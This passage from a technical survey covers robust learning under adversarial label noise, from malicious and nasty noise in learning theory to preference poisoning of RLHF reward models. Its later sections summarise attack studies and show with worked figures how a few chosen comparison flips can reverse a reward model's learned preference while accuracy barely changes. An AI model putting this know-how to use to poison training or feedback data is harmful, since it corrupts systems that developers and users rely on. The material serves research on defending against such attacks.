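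This is weaker than what held-out tests achieve with clean data, because the average includes the bad hypotheses, while a working test can pick out a perfect one. In the example, the average gives an error of about 10 per cent nearly every time, instead of an error of at least 99 per cent one time in ten.

### Fast learners for a known mix of posts

If a learner works for only one mix of posts, removing examples can change that mix and make the conversion fail. Blanc and colleagues prove that in this setting, for any factor r, however large, some class of rules has a polynomial-time learner that tolerates malicious noise at a certain rate, while no polynomial-time learner can tolerate nasty noise at 1/r of that rate.

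The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most practical cryptography relies on them. Nobody has proved that they exist, as Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not rule them out, because the new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes.

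One-way functions make it possible to build labels that look random to any fast algorithm that lacks a secret key. In the class of rules that Blanc and colleagues construct, about half the posts have labels of this kind. The labels on the other half spell out the codeword described in the previous section. The key can be computed from the codeword and an extra string, which is short enough for the learner to try every possibility.

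Once the nasty adversary has erased the codeword's few 1s, the sample contains no information about the key. A fast learner can then only guess on half the posts, so its overall error is about 25 per cent. Under malicious noise, contradictory labels still reveal the corrupted bits, so the learner can make its short list of codewords and test the resulting keys on the other half of the posts. In one version of the construction, every fast learner fails at a nasty noise rate of one in 65,536, but a fast learner can tolerate a malicious noise rate of about one in 7,500.

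The learner relies on knowing that honest examples of every bit will arrive. If any mix of posts were possible, the posts that spell out the 1s might never appear on the site. A malicious adversary could then supply false 0s for them without contradicting any honest example, and the learner would do no better than under nasty noise.

In the table's example, knowing the mix lowers the error that a learner with unlimited time can guarantee under nasty noise from 7.5 to 5 per cent. For a fast learner, it can make malicious noise manageable while nasty noise remains intractable. Blanc and colleagues built their class of rules for the proof, and they leave open how large the gap is for rules that arise naturally.

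### Learners that ignore contradictory pairs

In many learners, an approval and a rejection of the same post cancel out, so the contradiction isn't used as evidence. Minimising disagreements is one example, because adding such a pair gives every rule exactly one more disagreement and leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged. The counting method for symmetric functions also ignores such pairs, because it depends only on whether approvals or rejections are more numerous.

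For these learners, the gap between the two kinds of noise is at most about a factor of two, even when they work only for a known mix. If a fast learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, a fast learner with almost the same error tolerates nasty noise at any fixed fraction of η below one half. For example, if the first withstands 5 per cent malicious noise, the second can withstand slightly less than 2.5 per cent nasty noise. This holds because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many examples. To replace an honest rejection with a false approval of another post, the nasty adversary changes one example, while the malicious adversary needs an approval of the first post to cancel the honest rejection, as well as the false approval itself.

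The factor of two cannot be improved in general if one-way functions exist. Suppose the posts that reveal the key make up 5.5 per cent of the traffic. A nasty adversary with a noise rate of 3 per cent can flip the labels on half of them, so that they cancel the other half and the key is lost. A malicious adversary with a rate of 5 per cent can't do this, because honest examples of these posts still make up about 5.2 per cent of the sample, slightly more than the false ones it can add. Blanc and colleagues construct a class in which a fast learner can recover the key from this small surplus, even though it ignores every contradictory pair.

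## Endless streams of examples: withheld, selected and false rejections

The adversaries in the previous sections corrupted part of a finite sample. A labeller can also mislead a learner using only true labels, by choosing which ones to give. Learning in the limit is a good setting for studying this because the stream of examples never ends. If a useful rejection never arrives, the labeller has withheld it, and a larger sample would not have helped.

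### True rejections that teach nothing

Suppose the learner has a numbered list of candidate targets and can check whether any candidate includes any item, and the labeller eventually gives every item its correct label. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from the target on some item, and the label of that item eventually arrives and rules the candidate out. The learner therefore discards every wrong candidate ahead of the target and then stays with the target. The labeller can postpone this by delaying the useful labels but can't prevent it, so the order of the labels doesn't affect what the learner can find.

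A labeller that may stay silent can do much more harm. If it withholds every rejection, Gold's theorem applies, and the learner can't find every target in the family made up of all finite sets of numbers and the set of all numbers. Any single true rejection removes this problem, because it shows that the target is finite.

If we add an item, 0, that belongs to no target, the labeller can truthfully reject it whatever the target is. On the discussion site, 0 might be a blank post, which no moderator would accept. Rejecting 0 rules out no candidate, so it gives the learner no more information than approvals alone.

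Shinohara proved a general version of this, which Jain and Kinber (2007) survey in *Negative Data in Learning Languages*. Suppose every target leaves out at least n items, and the labeller must reject at least n items of its own choice. The learner can then learn exactly the families it could learn from approvals alone.

A learner can produce n true rejections without any help. At each step it lists the n smallest items that nobody has approved yet and treats them as rejected. If one of them belongs to the target, it is eventually approved and the learner replaces it with the next item. After finitely many steps, the list consists of the n smallest items outside the target and never changes again. An unhelpful labeller can reject exactly these items, which gives the learner no additional help.

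With the item 0 included, one freely chosen rejection is useless, but two different ones would help because they would rule out the set of all positive numbers, which excludes only 0. If there are infinitely many items that every candidate excludes, no fixed number of rejections is enough. Even ten thousand published removals of obvious spam could therefore provide no information about borderline posts.

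Jain and Kinber also show that one randomly drawn rejection can help when no fixed number of freely chosen ones can. To prove this, they assume that every finite set of rejected items has probability zero. No ordinary probability distribution over a countable set has this property, so the result doesn't directly apply to random sampling from real posts.

### Rejections that the labeller must include

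One remedy is to fix in advance, for each target, a finite set of rejections that the labeller must include. In a model by Motoki, the labeller may add any other true rejections. The family with the extra item 0 then becomes learnable with at most one required rejection per target. For a finite set, this can be any positive number outside the set, and the set of all positive numbers needs none. The learner ignores rejections of 0 and switches to a finite guess when it sees any other rejection.

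Baliga, Case and Jain studied how many rejections the labeller must give a learner in general. Suppose the target is the tenth candidate on the learner's list. Approvals will eventually rule out any of the nine earlier candidates that lack an item in the target. Each of the others includes an item outside the target, and the labeller can rule it out by rejecting that item. At most nine well-chosen rejections therefore lead the learner to the target, whatever else the labeller truthfully rejects.

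Baliga, Case and Jain proved that every family a program can learn from a complete list of labels is still learnable when the required set of rejections can be any finite size. A fixed limit on the size reduces what can be learned, since for every n some family is learnable with n + 1 required rejections but not with n.

Required rejections can also save time. If the target contains every number except one, a learner that sees only approvals can find the missing number by guessing the smallest number it hasn't seen, but it may have to revise this guess any number of times as the labeller approves more numbers. A single rejection identifies the missing number immediately.

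The labeller's freedom to add other rejections makes the model more realistic, because without it the labeller and the learner could use the rejections as a code. They might agree that a rejected post of 17 words means "the target is rule 17", provided that rule 17 rejects some post of that length. When the labeller can add other rejections, the learner can't tell which one carries the message. If the learner receives only the agreed rejections, Baliga, Case and Jain show that two are enough to learn any set whose members a program can list, and one is enough if the set is infinite. Even a complete list of labels isn't enough to learn all these sets. Because the extra power comes from the code, it is little evidence of how useful ordinary rejections are.

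### Counterexamples to the learner's own guesses

A labeller can also wait for the learner to make a mistake and then correct it. In a protocol by Jain and Kinber, the learner receives all the approvals as usual. Whenever its current guess includes an item outside the target, the labeller must reject one such item, called a negative counterexample. The labeller can no longer always choose to reject 0, because if the learner guesses "all positive numbers", any counterexample has to be a positive number.

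The learner can again work through its list of candidates. An approval rules out a candidate that lacks part of the target, and a counterexample rules out one that includes too much. This works for every family for which a program can list the candidates and check what belongs to each. Jain and Kinber show that for some families without such a program, the learner still needs the complete list of labels.

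The labeller can usually choose among many counterexamples, and some restrictions on this choice matter more than others. Suppose a moderator either accepts posts of any length or sets a maximum length. The maximum is in fact 200 words, and the learner first guesses that any length is acceptable.

| What the labeller must reject | What happens with a maximum of 200 words | Can the learner find every rule of this kind? |
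|---|---|---|
| Any post that the guess wrongly accepts | A rejected post of a million words shows only that some maximum exists | Yes, but it may need any number of revisions |
| The shortest such post | A rejected post of 201 words reveals the maximum | Yes, with at most one revision |
| Such a post, but only if it is shorter than the longest approved post | The labeller never has to reject anything, because every unacceptable post is longer than every approved one | No |

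In the first case, the learner switches to guessing that the maximum is the length of the longest approved post, and revises this guess whenever a longer post is approved. Jain and Kinber prove that, in general, requiring the smallest counterexample never makes a new family learnable but can greatly reduce the number of revisions. The smallest counterexample is more informative because the learner knows how the labeller chose it, so a rejection at 201 words implies that all shorter posts are acceptable. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) gives a general framework for learners that have this kind of knowledge about how examples are selected.

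The size limit in the last row does reduce learning power. Jain and Kinber introduced it because a teacher may need a very long time to find a large counterexample. The limit has no such effect if every target is infinite, because for any counterexample, a larger approved example eventually appears. For instance, if the moderator accepts exactly the posts with an even number of words, the labeller can reject a one-word post as soon as a longer approved post has appeared.

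The labeller can also withhold the counterexample and reveal only that the guess includes something unacceptable. The learner can still learn all the same families if it can test any finite number of guesses, because it can drop a candidate without knowing which item was wrong. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, some families are learnable with two tests that return counterexamples but not with any fixed number of tests that return only "yes" or "no".

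When the number of corrections is limited, restricting their size can even help the learner. Jain and Kinber (2005), in *On Learning Languages from Positive Data and a Limited Number of Short Counterexamples*, found families for which one "no" about a short counterexample helps the learner more than any fixed number of counterexamples of arbitrary size. Such a "no" also shows that the mistake lies below the largest item approved so far.

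A learner can reach the target with fewer revisions from counterexamples than from a complete list of labels, even though the complete list eventually contains more information. For some families, the learner needs at most 9 revisions with counterexamples but may need 1,022 with the complete list. Each counterexample shows an error in the current guess, while a labeller working through the complete list can leave the relevant rejection until much later.

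### Detecting falsehoods

Karbasi and colleagues use Gold's setting to study whether a program can determine if a language model produces false statements. The target is the set of all true statements, and a second set, G, contains everything the model can output. The program receives a stream of examples and can check whether any given statement is in G. It succeeds if, from some finite time onward, it correctly reports whether G contains a falsehood.

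Detection from true statements alone is possible for exactly those families in which a learner can identify the target. One half of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that has found the target can compare it with G one statement at a time and will eventually reach any falsehood G contains.

For the other half, Karbasi and colleagues use a detector to build a learner. The learner tests each candidate target as if it were the output of a language model. It drops any candidate that lacks a statement it has already seen. Any remaining candidate that is too large contains a falsehood, so the detector eventually flags that candidate. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests, and its guesses eventually settle on the target.

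Gold's obstacle therefore applies to detectors too. If the true statements could be any finite set of numbers or all numbers, no detector given only true statements can judge a model that outputs every number. By Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, detection is possible for the family consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, because the greatest common divisor of the approved numbers eventually identifies the target. They mistakenly present this family as another example where detection is impossible.

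If the stream eventually labels every statement as true or false, detection is possible for every countable family, meaning one whose targets form a numbered list. When a statement arrives labeled "false", the detector checks whether it is in G. The detector reports that the model produces no falsehoods until it finds a match, and from then on reports that the model produces them.

This method uses only the rejections, and only rejections of statements that the model would produce affect its result. If a labeller withholds those, the detector will never identify a faulty model, however many other falsehoods the labeller truthfully rejects. Those other rejections are as useless as rejections of the item 0.

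### What one lie can do

Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works when some rejections are false. Even one lie can make exact detection impossible if each statement receives only one label. Suppose the true statements are either a set A or A plus one more statement, x, and the model outputs x and everything in A.

An honest labeller marks x as true when it is true, and a labeller who may lie once can mark it as true when it is false. The detector receives the same stream in both cases, but the model produces a falsehood only in the second, so whatever the detector reports is wrong in one of them. The lie could also be a false rejection, with the labeller marking x as false in both cases.

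If the labeller can lie up to k times, the same problem arises whenever two candidate targets differ on at most 2k statements. The labeller can label half of the disputed statements to fit one candidate and half to fit the other, so either candidate could be the target with at most k lies.

If every two candidates differ in at least 2k + 1 statements, a learner that knows k can still find the target. It guesses the first candidate that contradicts at most k of the labels so far. The target never contradicts more than k labels, while every other candidate eventually contradicts at least k + 1. For a single lie, candidates must therefore differ in at least three statements. After finding the target, the learner can compare it with G as before.

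Repeated labels also solve the problem if the labeller has to label every statement again and again and lies only finitely often. The detector can then rely on the latest label for each statement, because a true label eventually replaces every false one. It doesn't need to know how many lies there will be. A weaker goal would also help in the example with x. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking only whether the share of falsehoods exceeds some threshold, and a single statement can't change that share in an infinite set of outputs.

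### Pairs of items with opposite labels

Some kinds of feedback make the labeller show the same rejected item repeatedly. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives pairs of items with opposite labels but isn't told which item is acceptable. Every acceptable item must eventually appear in some pair.

Each rule in the earlier example accepts every item except one. A learner that receives single approvals cannot identify the rule if even one approval may be false, because the labeller can approve every item in turn. This stream fits every rule, with the approval of the excluded item as the one lie. In a stream of pairs, every true pair contains the excluded item, since no other item is unacceptable. The learner counts how many pairs lack each item and guesses that the item with the lowest count is the excluded one.

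Suppose the excluded item is 3 and the first six pairs are (3, 0), (3, 1), (0, 4), (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 5). The third pair is false. Item 3 is missing from one pair, items 0 and 4 from four pairs each, and items 1, 2 and 5 from five each. As more true pairs arrive, the count for 3 stays at one while all the others grow without limit. Li and colleagues prove that this method works despite any finite number of false pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

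Pairs can also be less informative than approvals, because they don't show which item is acceptable. If two candidate targets have no items in common, one true approval distinguishes them. But a stream that pairs each item of the first with an item of the second fits both candidates, however long it runs.

An infinite number of false pairs defeats the learner even if they are extremely rare. For any two targets, some pair fits both, and the labeller can fill almost the entire stream with copies of it. The labeller then adds the informative pairs for both targets so slowly that the number of false ones stays within any limit that keeps growing. A low rate of false pairs therefore doesn't protect the learner when the labeller also controls how quickly informative pairs arrive.

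Li and colleagues obtain a better guarantee by comparing the number of false pairs with the learner's progress. Suppose no two candidates exclude the same item, and each excludes at most c items. The learner succeeds if the number of different acceptable items in true pairs eventually stays more than c above the number of false pairs.

### Producing new items despite false approvals

A generator has an easier task than a detector. It doesn't have to name the target or judge every statement, and only has to produce new items that, from some time onward, all belong to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that approvals are enough for every countable family still holds when many of the approvals are false:

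| False approvals in the stream | Producing new acceptable items | Eventually producing a fixed share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| A finite number | Possible for every countable family | Possible for every countable family |
| Infinitely many, but a share that shrinks to zero | Possible for every countable family | Impossible for some |
| A constant share | Impossible for some, even finite ones | Impossible for some |

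*Generation from Noisy Examples* proves the first result in the middle column. Roughly, the generator can ignore the first half of the examples it has seen, because once the stream is long enough, all the false approvals are in that half. One lie about x defeats a detector, which has to decide whether x is true, but a generator can produce something else.

*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) extended this to infinitely many false approvals, provided that their share of the stream shrinks to zero. The labeller may also withhold infinitely many members of the target. The generator ranks the candidate targets and demotes a candidate each time too many examples fall outside it. It demotes the true target only finitely often but keeps demoting candidates that fit badly. It then produces items that the leading candidates have in common.

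A constant share of false approvals is harder for the generator to handle. Suppose the labeller may make up to 10 per cent of the approvals false. There are eleven topics, each with an endless supply of posts, and the moderator forbids exactly one of them. The labeller approves posts from all eleven topics in rotation, so each topic supplies about 9.1 per cent of the approvals and the stream stays within the limit whichever topic is forbidden. No topic is safe for the generator, because these approvals cannot identify the forbidden one, however many there are. One true rejection of a post from the forbidden topic would identify it.

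The labeller could not do this with fewer than ten candidate targets. The shares of the stream that fall outside each candidate would add up to less than 100 per cent, so some share of the stream would have to belong to all of them. The generator could then stay safe by outputting only items common to all the candidates.

The last column of the table covers a more demanding goal that depends on how much of the target a generator eventually produces. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured this share because a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would otherwise count as a successful generator of English, although it covers almost none of the language. With clean approvals, the share can be at least one eighth for every countable family. Mehrotra and colleagues show that a finite number of false approvals doesn't reduce it, but infinitely many, however rare, can bring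 it to zero for some families.

Limiting the order of the examples restores coverage. Suppose the items have a standard order, perhaps from simple to complex, and the nth example, if it is true, must come from the first Mn items of the target. If the share of false approvals shrinks to zero, the generator can eventually produce nearly 1/(2M) of the target, or almost a quarter for M = 2. Mehrotra and colleagues compare this limit to training language models on easier material first.

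### When a single false approval matters

These guarantees for generators hold for countable families and don't bound how long success takes. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, found uncountable families for which a single false approval makes generation impossible. In their example, the items are the integers and there are two types of target. Targets of the first type contain 0 and all integers above some point. Targets of the second type exclude 0 and contain all negative integers. The rest of each target is arbitrary.

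When all approvals are true, the generator can produce negative numbers until 0 appears and then switch to larger and larger positive numbers. One false approval of 0 makes the appearance of 0 useless as a signal, and Bai and colleagues prove that no other method works. Withholding just the true approval of 0 has the same effect.

They also found a family for which a generator can succeed if it is given the maximum number of false approvals, whatever that number is, but not if it is told only that the number is finite. If the maximum is k, then k + 1 approvals of a certain kind prove that at least one is true. Without a known maximum, no finite number of these approvals is enough to prove this.

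A deadline also makes a single lie harmful. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) considers generators that must succeed after a number of examples that doesn't depend on their order. Suppose there are infinitely many topics and the moderator accepts or forbids each topic as a whole. If every approval is true, the first example reveals an acceptable topic, and the generator can produce posts on it from then on.

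If one approval may be false, the generator has to wait for two different posts on the same topic. The labeller can delay the second post for as long as it likes by moving on to new topics, so the generator eventually succeeds, but the labeller controls when. Li and Zhang prove that every generator has this problem. They also show that if a generator can handle a family by a deadline with one false approval, the family can also be handled with any fixed number of false approvals, although the deadline may be later.

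### Letting the learner ask

A learner that can choose which items to ask about doesn't have to wait for the labeller to reveal a useful rejection. In a model by Charikar and Pabbaraju, the generator may ask after each example whether one particular item belongs to the target, and it gets a true answer. Bai and colleagues show that a finite number of these questions doesn't extend what a generator can do. An unlimited number does help with some uncountable families.

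With unlimited questions, the learner can even identify the target in every countable family. It can ask about all the items in a fixed order, which gives it the complete list of labels that Gold's learner needed. The labeller can't withhold a rejection that the learner asks for. Because the learner chooses the order of its questions, the time it needs depends on the target but not on how the labeller orders the examples.

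This guarantee depends on honest answers. If the learner may ask about each item only once and the labeller lies about x, the learner again can't distinguish two targets that differ only in x. If the learner may repeat its questions and the labeller lies only finitely often, the learner can rely on the latest answer for each item. But repetition doesn't help if the labeller gives the same false answer about x every time.

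## Corrupted comparisons in the training of reward models

Suppose the discussion site adds an assistant that answers members' questions, and trains it with a reward model fitted to labellers' comparisons of answers. Each comparison records an approval of one answer and a rejection of the other, so flipping it falsifies both. The site then can't rely on honest approvals, as it can when it collects rejections separately and only those are corrupt.

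Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single answers differ from comparisons because a hostile user can choose to cast only false approvals or only false rejections. Some systems collect only one kind of vote. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1 per cent of messages, and the researchers raised its share to 10 per cent of a million training examples. A hostile user can add false approvals to such data but can reject a message only by staying silent. The resampling also gives each reaction, false or honest, about 110 times the weight it had in the original traffic, relative to a message without one.

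### A rare feature and a few chosen flips

Suppose the site has 100,000 comparisons, and in 1,000 of them exactly one of the two answers advises the reader to see a doctor. Honest labellers prefer that answer 90 per cent of the time. If the reward model learns the value of this advice only from these 1,000 comparisons, and other differences between the answers cancel out, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the advice a score of ln(900/100), or about 2.2 points. The table shows what happens when an adversary flips some of the comparisons.

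| Comparisons flipped | Choices for the advice | Choices against | Share for | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 400 at random from the whole dataset | about 897 | about 103 | 89.7% | 2.16 |
| 400 chosen | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 |
| 500 chosen | 400 | 600 | 40% | −0.41 |

The 400 chosen flips affect 40 per cent of the comparisons about the advice but only 0.4 per cent of the dataset. If the adversary flipped 400 comparisons at random, only about four of them would be about the advice. An adversary flipping at random would have to flip half of the dataset, or 50,000 comparisons, to make the preference even.

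No method can recover the honest labellers' preference from the evenly split comparisons alone. If they had disliked the advice just as strongly, an adversary could have flipped 400 comparisons the other way and produced the same 500 choices on each side.

The adversary in this example must be able to read the data and choose what to change, which is the power that defines nasty noise. An adversary who can only add comparisons needs 800 of them, because the 900 honest choices for the advice stay in the dataset. Hired labellers who receive their pairs at random have even less power. They would have to supply about 44 per cent of all the labels to make the preference even, although their lies would again make up only 0.4 per cent of the data. Random assignment therefore protects a site, but the site loses this protection if users choose which answers to rate.

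The damage would hardly show in a standard accuracy test. If the flips reverse the sign of the score, the reward model's agreement with honest labellers on comparisons about the advice falls from 90 to 10 per cent. Those comparisons are 1 per cent of the total, so overall accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points.

### Guarantees when the adversary can alter answers and labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees against an adversary that reads the whole dataset and then alters up to a share η of the comparisons (ε in the paper). The adversary can change the answers as well as the labels. The learner has to find a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) whose expected reward is close to the best possible. The theory assumes the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an output.

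Their method fits the scores to only the best-fitting share 1 − η of the comparisons. It keeps the comparisons that best fit the current scores, refits the scores to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Suppose the adversary has flipped 200 comparisons of its choice in the example, so the counts are 700 to 300, and the method removes its full allowance of 200 from these comparisons. It gets the best fit by dropping 200 choices against the advice, which leaves 700 to 100, or 87.5 per cent, close to the 90 per cent before the flips. With 400 flips, however, the counts are 500 to 500, and dropping 400 choices from either side fits equally well.

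The strongest guarantee needs uniform coverage, which means the two answers in a pair must differ often enough along every combination of features. The number ξ measures this for the least covered combination, and the theorem requires it to be at least 5η, where η is the corrupted fraction of the dataset. If the site records the doctor's advice as 1 or 0, the answers differ on it in 1 per cent of pairs, so ξ is at most 1 per cent. The theorem then covers corruption of at most 0.2 per cent of the dataset, half of what the adversary needs to even out the preference.

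Even below that limit, the bound on lost reward is proportional to η/ξ times a factor that is large in practice. The factor is about 180 when η = 0.2 per cent, δ = 0.01 and the features have length at most 1. The guarantee is therefore informative only if corrupted comparisons are far rarer than comparisons about the rarest feature.

Real data rarely cover every combination of features, so Mandal and colleagues also give guarantees under weaker conditions. The table leaves out constants and assumes a large dataset.

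| What the comparisons must cover | Lost reward is at most proportional to | If η falls to a sixteenth, the bound falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | nearly η | nearly a sixteenth |
| Every combination on which the best policy's outputs differ from those in the data | η^(1/4) | a half |
| The same, and the best policy's average features must also be well covered | √η | a quarter |

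All three bounds grow with the number of features, d, and with the number of steps in an output. The last is proportional to d^(3/2), a factor of about 31,600 for 1,000 features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations, in a grid world, and left tests on large language models to later work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to systems with several agents.

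### Guarantees when only the labels are corrupt

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an adversary that can change labels but not answers. Their method adds a separate correction for each comparison to the difference between the two scores before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A penalty on the total size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. When a recorded choice strongly contradicts the scores, the method can fit it with a correction instead of changing the scores. This caps each comparison's influence on the scores, however implausible the recorded choice is.

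Suppose s of the n labels are corrupt and the model has K separate scores to learn. The theorem bounds the squared error in the score differences, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset, by a constant times (s + K)/n. If s is no larger than K, the bound is of the same order as with clean labels. The error goes to zero as the dataset grows, provided s grows more slowly than n. This condition fails if an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the labels, however small.

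Averaging the squared error also hides damage to rare features. With 400 flips in 100,000 comparisons, the bound is at least 1.02, even with the smallest constant the theorem permits. Completely reversing the score for the doctor's advice, from +2.2 to −2.2, produces a squared error of about 19.3 on 1 per cent of the comparisons, which adds only 0.19 to the average. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the reward model penalises what honest labellers wanted it to reward.

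In experiments with simulated robots, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from a known reward and then flipped the clearest comparisons in each batch. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, a running robot, as a percentage of the return from training on the true reward.

| Comparisons flipped | Ordinary training | Robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 84% | 87% |
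| 25% | 9% | 21% |

The robust method helped at the two higher rates, but at 25 per cent it recovered little of the performance lost to the flips. The results also varied considerably between runs.

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues combined the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They trained Llama-2 7B on existing human comparisons, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers. In dialogue, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 59.9 per cent of the time with ordinary DPO and 64.1 per cent with the combined method. In summarisation, the figures were 57.7 and 62.1 per cent. The method treated 1.2 per cent of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8 per cent of the summarisation comparisons as outliers. It also beat ordinary DPO after the researchers flipped labels at random, but they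 did not test deliberately chosen flips on language models.

### How many flips an adversary needs

A defender can also ask how many flips an adversary would need to produce a particular result. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, answer this for a simple form of DPO in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Training stops at weights where the gradients from all the comparisons sum to zero. Flipping a comparison changes its gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights. To make training stop at chosen weights, the adversary therefore needs flips whose changes exactly cancel the total gradient at those weights.

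In the example, suppose the adversary wants the advice to score zero. At that score, each comparison pulls with strength one half in the direction of the recorded choice, so the 900 choices for the advice and 100 against leave a net pull of 400. Each flip reverses a pull of one half and changes the total by 1, so the adversary needs 400 flips, as before. The paper's general lower bound is 200 flips because it allows for answers that differ by up to twice as much.

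A bound of this kind can prove that a small number of flips cannot produce a given result. It does not find the smallest attack that would, and deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard in general. An adversary who has to add comparisons instead of flipping them may need many more. Yang and colleagues cite *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) as showing that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. However, the attacks in these papers target an entire policy, and reversing the learned preference for one rare feature can take far fewer changes.

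Most practical defences assume errors milder than those from a deliberate attack. *PORT* (2026) sorts these defences into methods that soften all the labels, remove suspect comparisons or give suspect comparisons less weight. Softening every label by the same amount leaves a 500 to 500 split unchanged. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the comparison, which suits errors that cluster on certain kinds of answer. But such a method would still need information from outside the 1,000 comparisons about which choices were false to undo the even split.

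### Experiments with flipped comparisons

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of chosen and random flips on a language model. The experiment used LLaMA-7B and a dataset of 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. The attack aimed to make the model's answers longer, which would raise costs for users who pay by the token (a word or part of a word). It flipped 5 per cent of the comparisons, selecting those whose reversal would strongly favour longer answers while changing the harmlessness scores as little as possible. The control flipped the same number at random, but only from comparisons in which labellers had preferred the shorter answer.

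| | Clean data | 5% random flips | 5% chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean system's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Reward model's accuracy on harmlessness | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Answers that a separate classifier rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Every flip in the control also favoured longer answers, so flips drawn from the whole dataset would probably have affected length less. The gap between chosen and random flips is therefore likely to be larger than the table shows. The chosen flips also reduced harmlessness less, which makes them harder to notice.

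The advantage of choosing which comparisons to corrupt held at corruption rates from 3 to 20 per cent but not at 1 per cent. This fits the worked example, because two answers nearly always differ in length, so thousands of honest comparisons bear on length and a small number of flips has little effect.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simple defence: removing the 5 per cent of comparisons that the reward model fitted worst. The share of longer answers fell from 73 to 65 per cent, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 12.0 per cent. One likely reason is that some of the removed comparisons were honest and informative.

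An attacker needs to flip fewer comparisons when the targeted outcome is rarer. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped comparisons to raise or lower the scores of particular outcomes in simulated control tasks, product recommendation and a LLaMA-7B reward model. In the most extreme case, flipping 0.3 per cent of the comparisons achieved the attacker's goal every time, though many other cases needed between 1 and 10 per cent. The most effective way to choose which comparisons to flip varied by task, and none of the defences tested worked consistently.

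The adversary's choice of which comparisons to corrupt matters even when it is not aiming for a particular outcome. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between assistant answers. Randomly flipping about 16 per cent of the comparisons halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for the smaller model, while the larger model required about 33 per cent.

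Wu then flipped 30 per cent of the comparisons in two ways. Flipping those with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. In the smaller model, the small-gap flips reversed 40 per cent of the preferences and the large-gap flips reversed 23 per cent. Flipping 50 per cent at random, which leaves no information in the labels, reversed 44 per cent.

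These results seem to conflict with those of Bukharin and colleagues, who found that flipping the clearest comparisons was ruinous at 25 per cent. But their robots' reward models trained repeatedly on new behaviour, with labels computed from a known reward, whereas Wu used a fixed set of human judgements about text. It would be unsafe to protect only the close comparisons, or only the clear ones, based on either experiment.

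Accuracy was a poor indicator of corruption in Wu's experiments too, falling by only 0.9 percentage points at 10 per cent random corruption. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the clean model. The model trained with 50 per cent of comparisons flipped chose answers no better than random picks, yet its own scores for them kept rising as the number of available answers increased. Statistical tests could detect 10 per cent corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

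Asking labellers to check their own records may not help much. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

A corrupted preference doesn't always carry over into what a system writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO on training data in which 10 per cent of the comparisons were hostile, favouring negative remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded less often in the systems' own answers than their learned preferences would suggest. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and need not make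 either likely.

*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 language models and found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoning. The effect of the attacks had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data.

### What one user's votes can implant

Users of commercial chatbots usually can't edit the training data, but they can often vote on the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied how much a single user could change with votes alone. The user could choose the questions and the votes, but every answer had to come from the model. The user could word a question so that the model sometimes gave a false answer, then approve the false answers and reject the true ones.

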